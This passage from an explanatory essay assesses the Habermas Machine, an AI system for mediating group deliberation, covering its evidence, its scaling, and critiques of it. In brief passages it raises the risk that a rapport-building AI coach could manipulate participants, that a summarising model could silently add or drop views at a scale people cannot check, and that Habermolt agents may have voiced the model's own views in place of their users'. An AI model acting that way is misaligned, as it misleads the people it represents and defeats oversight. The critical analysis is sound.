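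The evidence that people saw the statements as fair is weaker than the *Science* paper's summary suggests. The summary says that outside judges rated the machine higher than human mediators for perceived fairness, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* repeats the claim. But the judges' scores for fair summary and for inclusion of minority views did not differ significantly between the two. The claim may rest on the judges' impression that the machine was more impartial, but an impartial mediator can still leave out someone's view.

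In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. In the example with three statements, someone who hears that an algorithm has found the group's common ground may not realise that another defensible rule would have chosen a different statement. The Knight essay sensibly recommends explaining clearly how the system works, but people might trust it less once they understand it.

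### When some people have more at stake

In an e-letter responding to the *Science* paper, Spang and Coeckelbergh object that counting everyone equally may be unfair if the issue affects some people much more than others.

If the three statements in the example were about cutting a disability benefit that only Persons 4 and 5 receive, pairwise voting would still pick A, which they both strongly reject. Scores would register the strength of their objection, but would also give people a reason to exaggerate. Pairwise voting ignores how strongly people feel, which protects the count from this kind of manipulation but also prevents it from reflecting unequal stakes.

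The Knight essay has only a partial reply. It notes that a decision may affect many more people than took part in the discussion, and expresses the hope that AI will make it possible to include more of them. That would give more benefit claimants a vote, but each vote would count the same as one from somebody with nothing to lose. The essay describes the voting rule as adjustable, so designers could give extra weight to those most affected. Somebody would then have to decide who those people are, which is often part of the political dispute.

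Participants can also explain their circumstances in their written opinions, but in caucus mediation the others see those explanations only if the machine includes them in the statement. In a citizens' assembly, Persons 4 and 5 could tell the other three directly what losing the benefit would mean for them.

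## Moving to large groups and public decisions

In April and May 2023, Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly, the closest the *Science* study came to a real public consultation. They worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that has run such assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks. In each session they discussed three questions in small groups, following the same procedure as in the main experiments.

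Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. On five questions they found some evidence of this:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | Strong |
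| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Weaker |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Weaker |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Weaker |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that could easily be due to chance. Views on the other two questions, the retirement age and the value of the internet, showed no clear shift.

The asylum result is striking because a minority position became a majority one on a subject that divides the country. But these were exploratory analyses, and the three weaker results passed only the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time even if nobody's views had changed. The assembly had no comparison group that considered the same questions without the machine. Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with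 the left, while the shift on national pride went the other way. This pattern might raise suspicions of political bias in the model, but the researchers found no significant link between the lean of the statements and the direction people moved.

The assembly also consisted of about 40 separate groups, each with its own statements, which nobody combined into a common text. It left out the stages in which a real assembly gathers facts and hears from experts.

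Summerfield has nevertheless described the tool as "ready to go". That may be true of the software, but an assembly that used it would still need people for the jobs Tessler says it can't do, such as checking facts and moderating. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) reports that the designers have said they don't intend to use the tool publicly.

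### Checking a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions

The amount of text is no longer much of an obstacle. Opinions in the experiments averaged 65 words, so 1,000 of them would come to 65,000 words, which Gemini 1.5 could take in at once by 2024. Judging whether the resulting statement is any good is harder. In their 2025 essay, Tessler and his co-authors call this a problem of scalable oversight, the field of AI safety that looks for ways to check work too large or too hard for a person to check unaided.

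In a group of five, a member can compare the statement with five short paragraphs. With 1,000 opinions, the machine could add a view that nobody expressed, or leave out one that 200 people share, and readers would have no easy way to notice. Tessler and his co-authors also worry about training a system to maximise approval in a large and varied group, because a short, bland statement may be the safest way to win it.

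*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this worry. It compared ten ways of turning the same set of opinions into one statement. Two AI judges scored the statements on how well they represented participants and, on a scale of 1 to 5, how close they came to a usable policy. The judges gave the most representative method, which used Schulze voting, only 2.2 and 1.5 for usability. Telling a model to be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found the specific statements much less representative, but the other saw little difference, so the trade-off may be milder than it first appears. AI agents also wrote the opinions on their users' behalf, and people might have judged the statements differently.

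Tessler and his co-authors suggest two ways of checking large deliberations. One is to have AI systems criticise the statement, or debate its flaws with each other. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in text summaries. The other, which they consider perhaps the most promising, is to split the task into pieces that a person can check. They give the example of 1,000 residents discussing a local issue:

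| Stage | Input for each statement | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tables | 10 people's opinions | 100 |
| 10 clusters | 10 table statements | 10 |
| Whole group | 10 cluster statements | 1 |

That makes 111 statements, each open to inspection. To trace an opinion through to the final text, a resident would read 31 short documents instead of 1,001: the ten opinions from their table, the ten table statements in their cluster, the ten cluster statements and the final text.

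But errors can add up even when every step looks reasonable. Suppose that a simple majority controls each statement. A view could then control the final text with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters. That is 216 people, fewer than 22% of residents. A different view could have 300 supporters, three at every table, and vanish at the first stage. The Habermas Machine treats minorities better than simple majority rule would, at least on average and in small groups, but it is unknown whether that would hold through three rounds of summarising. The essay also leaves open who would vote on the statements at the upper levels.

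The proposed scheme appears to be untested. The nearest real example is the Taiwanese government's 2024 public consultation on scam adverts that used deepfakes. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to mirror the population. These people met online at tables of ten, where participants had to persuade the other nine before their idea could advance. Language models then combined the ideas, which Tang says would usually take human facilitators a week.

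This suggests that small tables can feed into a national consultation. It doesn't test the Habermas Machine's version, because the people at each table talked to one another, and Tang doesn't report any measure of how faithfully the combined result reflected the tables. Tang counts it as an advantage that "the most drastic proposals never rise above the table level", but a filter that strong can also remove a drastic proposal that is right.

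### Proposed uses

Tessler and his co-authors think some of the most practical early uses may be local, such as in university governance, neighbourhood associations, school boards and non-profits. These uses also fit the evidence best, since many such bodies are small and need an agreed text.

They also propose using AI mediation in online public forums. It could help people with opposing views write fact-checking notes for social media posts, or help the public set the agenda for a citizens' assembly. In deliberative polls, it could lower the cost of mediation and let more people take part. Mediators in these polls mostly make sure that everyone gets a chance to speak, so a machine that drafts new policy statements would also change the format. More speculatively, political parties could use it to negotiate the wording of a law, or countries the wording of a treaty. All sides would have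 to agree to this beforehand, and might leave the most important details to ordinary negotiation.

In every case, Tessler and his co-authors want the machine's outputs to be proposals that people can criticise, revise, approve or reject. This condition matters most when the machine suggests a plan no participant had thought of, which they see as a possible use. It fits poorly with jury deliberation, which the *Science* paper lists as a potential use, because the outcome binds someone who isn't in the room.

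The existing procedure doesn't fully meet the condition either, because its ballot always produces a winner. A public body would need to hold a separate vote on whether to accept the winner, and say in advance what happens if people reject it.

### Risks in real use

Participants in the experiments had little reason to be insincere, because no policy depended on the result. If a school's budget were at stake, some parents might exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their views, and people who used the system often could learn which exaggerations work. Tessler and his co-authors suggest attacking the system to find its weaknesses, finding ways to detect insincere answers, and designing rules that encourage honesty, though these are topics for research more than remedies. A ranked ballot removes one reason to exaggerate when voting, but it doesn't stop people from exaggerating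 in their written opinions.

The essay also proposes using AI to coach people before a discussion, by answering their questions and helping them put their views into words. This could help the less confident writers whom the machine may misread. But a chatbot that builds rapport with people is also well placed to manipulate them. Tessler and his co-authors call for careful monitoring and suggest that the AI could draw on a vetted, balanced set of sources. But someone has to choose those sources, and a government consulting people about its own policy has an interest in which ones are included.

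They ask about privacy and about who should train and run the system, but don't answer either question. Privacy is a particular problem for the scheme with 100 tables. To check a table's statement, somebody has to compare it with the ten opinions behind it, which caucus mediation normally keeps private. Removing the names would help, but ten neighbours might still recognise one another.

They have no technical fix for the loss of personal ties. They weigh this loss against the benefit of including people who would otherwise have no say, and note that participants in the experiments usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show that participants trusted one another.

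Tessler also co-wrote a broader account of the dangers, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2025), which considers how AI could affect what voters know, how elections work and the principles behind them. The paper has 23 authors, including Sætra, one of the Habermas Machine's critics. In their 2024 preprint, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, they describe cheap political persuasion, fake videos, and activists who use AI to challenge voters' registrations in bulk. They also warn that AI could concentrate power in governments and a handful of companies, and that these companies could make decisions that should belong to the public.

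The warning most relevant to AI mediation is that when a policy fails, it may be unclear whether a person or a machine made the decision. The preprint mentions an airline that tried to avoid blame for its chatbot's bad advice by calling the chatbot a separate legal entity. A council could similarly try to avoid blame for an unpopular policy by pointing to a machine-written statement that residents had endorsed. Treating the statement as a proposal helps with accountability only if a named official has to justify accepting it.

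### Whether people would take part

Some people may distrust the process because an algorithm is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this with 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, three done by AI and three by humans. When AI did the task, people were less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be worse. The differences were modest, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations respectively.

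People were especially wary of AI that summarises contributions, organises arguments or combines opinions, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does. They were much less wary of AI that checks facts, which the machine can't do. This comparison between tasks was exploratory, but it suggests that researchers and the public have different ideas about where AI would be useful.

Attitudes towards AI also strongly affected people's willingness to take part. Those who saw more benefits and fewer risks in AI were about as willing to join an AI-run deliberation as a human-run one, while sceptics were less willing to join an AI-run one. An assembly could therefore match the population on age, region and income and still have too few members who distrust AI. The virtual assembly did not select people by their attitudes to AI, so its sample may have had this problem.

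The respondents judged descriptions of a system they hadn't used, and they might have liked it once they tried it. Tessler and his co-authors hope to reduce distrust by explaining the system clearly, publishing evidence that it works, and letting participants correct its predictions about them. But the chance to correct predictions can only reassure people who have already agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people will have to make that decision before they have any experience of AI in deliberation.

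### Whether the problem is technical

Oleart and Palomo Hernández reject the whole approach as "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix political problems. They think the main problem with citizens' assemblies is that they take the conflict out of politics and treat people as isolated individuals, and that faster or larger assemblies would do the same to more people. They would rather strengthen the organisations through which people gain power together, such as parties, trade unions and social movements. They also object to relying on Google, which they see as part of the problem.

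Oleart and Palomo Hernández give the example of a European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds, which they observed in 2023. The organisers gave participants goggles to meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission. Oleart and Palomo Hernández say that this added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for older people and those less confident with technology to take part. The panel used ordinary video calls for almost the whole session. This is a fair warning about gimmicks, but weak evidence against the Habermas Machine, where people only read, write and rank.

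Their description of the machine is also partly wrong. They write that participants only rank statements, but participants also write the opinions and critiques that shape those statements. This undermines their phrase "deliberation without citizens", but not their main argument, which would apply even to a perfect mediator.

The disagreement is largely about why governments fail to do what people want. Tessler and his co-authors write that many decision-making bodies struggle to reflect people's interests simply because they lack information about the range of views. That is plausible for a school board that has never asked parents what they think. But a government may know what people want and have other priorities, or powerful groups to please. A better summary of public opinion would then change little, because it gives nobody the power to make the government act on it. Summerfield and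 colleagues, including Tessler, give a milder version of this warning when they say that people should be wary of "naïve technosolutionism".

### AI stand-ins for citizens

Tang compares automated deliberation to sending a robot to the gym. The robot lifts far more weight and gets the top score, but its owner gets no exercise. An unsigned passage on archive.tw, almost certainly by Tang, applies the same comparison to the Habermas Machine. The passage describes the machine as interviewing people, building a "digital twin" of each and letting the twins deliberate.

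People using the Habermas Machine still write, criticise and vote for themselves. Its predicted rankings are a small step towards a digital twin, but it uses them only to choose the shortlist.

The comparison fits another line of Tessler's work much better. In 2023 Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, including Tessler and Bakker, proposed using language models as digital representatives in collective decisions. Low and colleagues explain that a representative is faithful under this proposal if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person there. Tang's objection is that a representative could pass that test while the person learned nothing and met nobody.

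Low and colleagues, who include Bakker but not Tessler, built Habermolt, a public website based on a similar idea. An AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views, and can then join deliberations without asking them. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks the candidate statements. Users can correct anything it does, and they get a weekly email with one of its recent actions to review.

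In practice, only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the agents may also have been expressing the language model's usual view of the subject instead of their users' views. Opinions the agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, although only 33 opinions followed such an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words.

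Organisers might also want to use stand-ins to predict what a real assembly would decide. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested whether simulated groups agree as often as human ones, using records of 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each AI agent one person's initial answer and let the agents discuss the puzzle. For the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the simulated ones, depending on the model's settings. Agreement was also a poor sign that a group had the right answer. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 74% of the groups in the model's reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

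Most political questions, unlike logic puzzles, have no correct answer. Shao also tested a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, where the agents stuck to their opinions more than people did and agreed less. That result is tentative because the test involved only 20 people in five groups. But it means that a simulated citizens' assembly could either overestimate or underestimate how much real citizens would agree.
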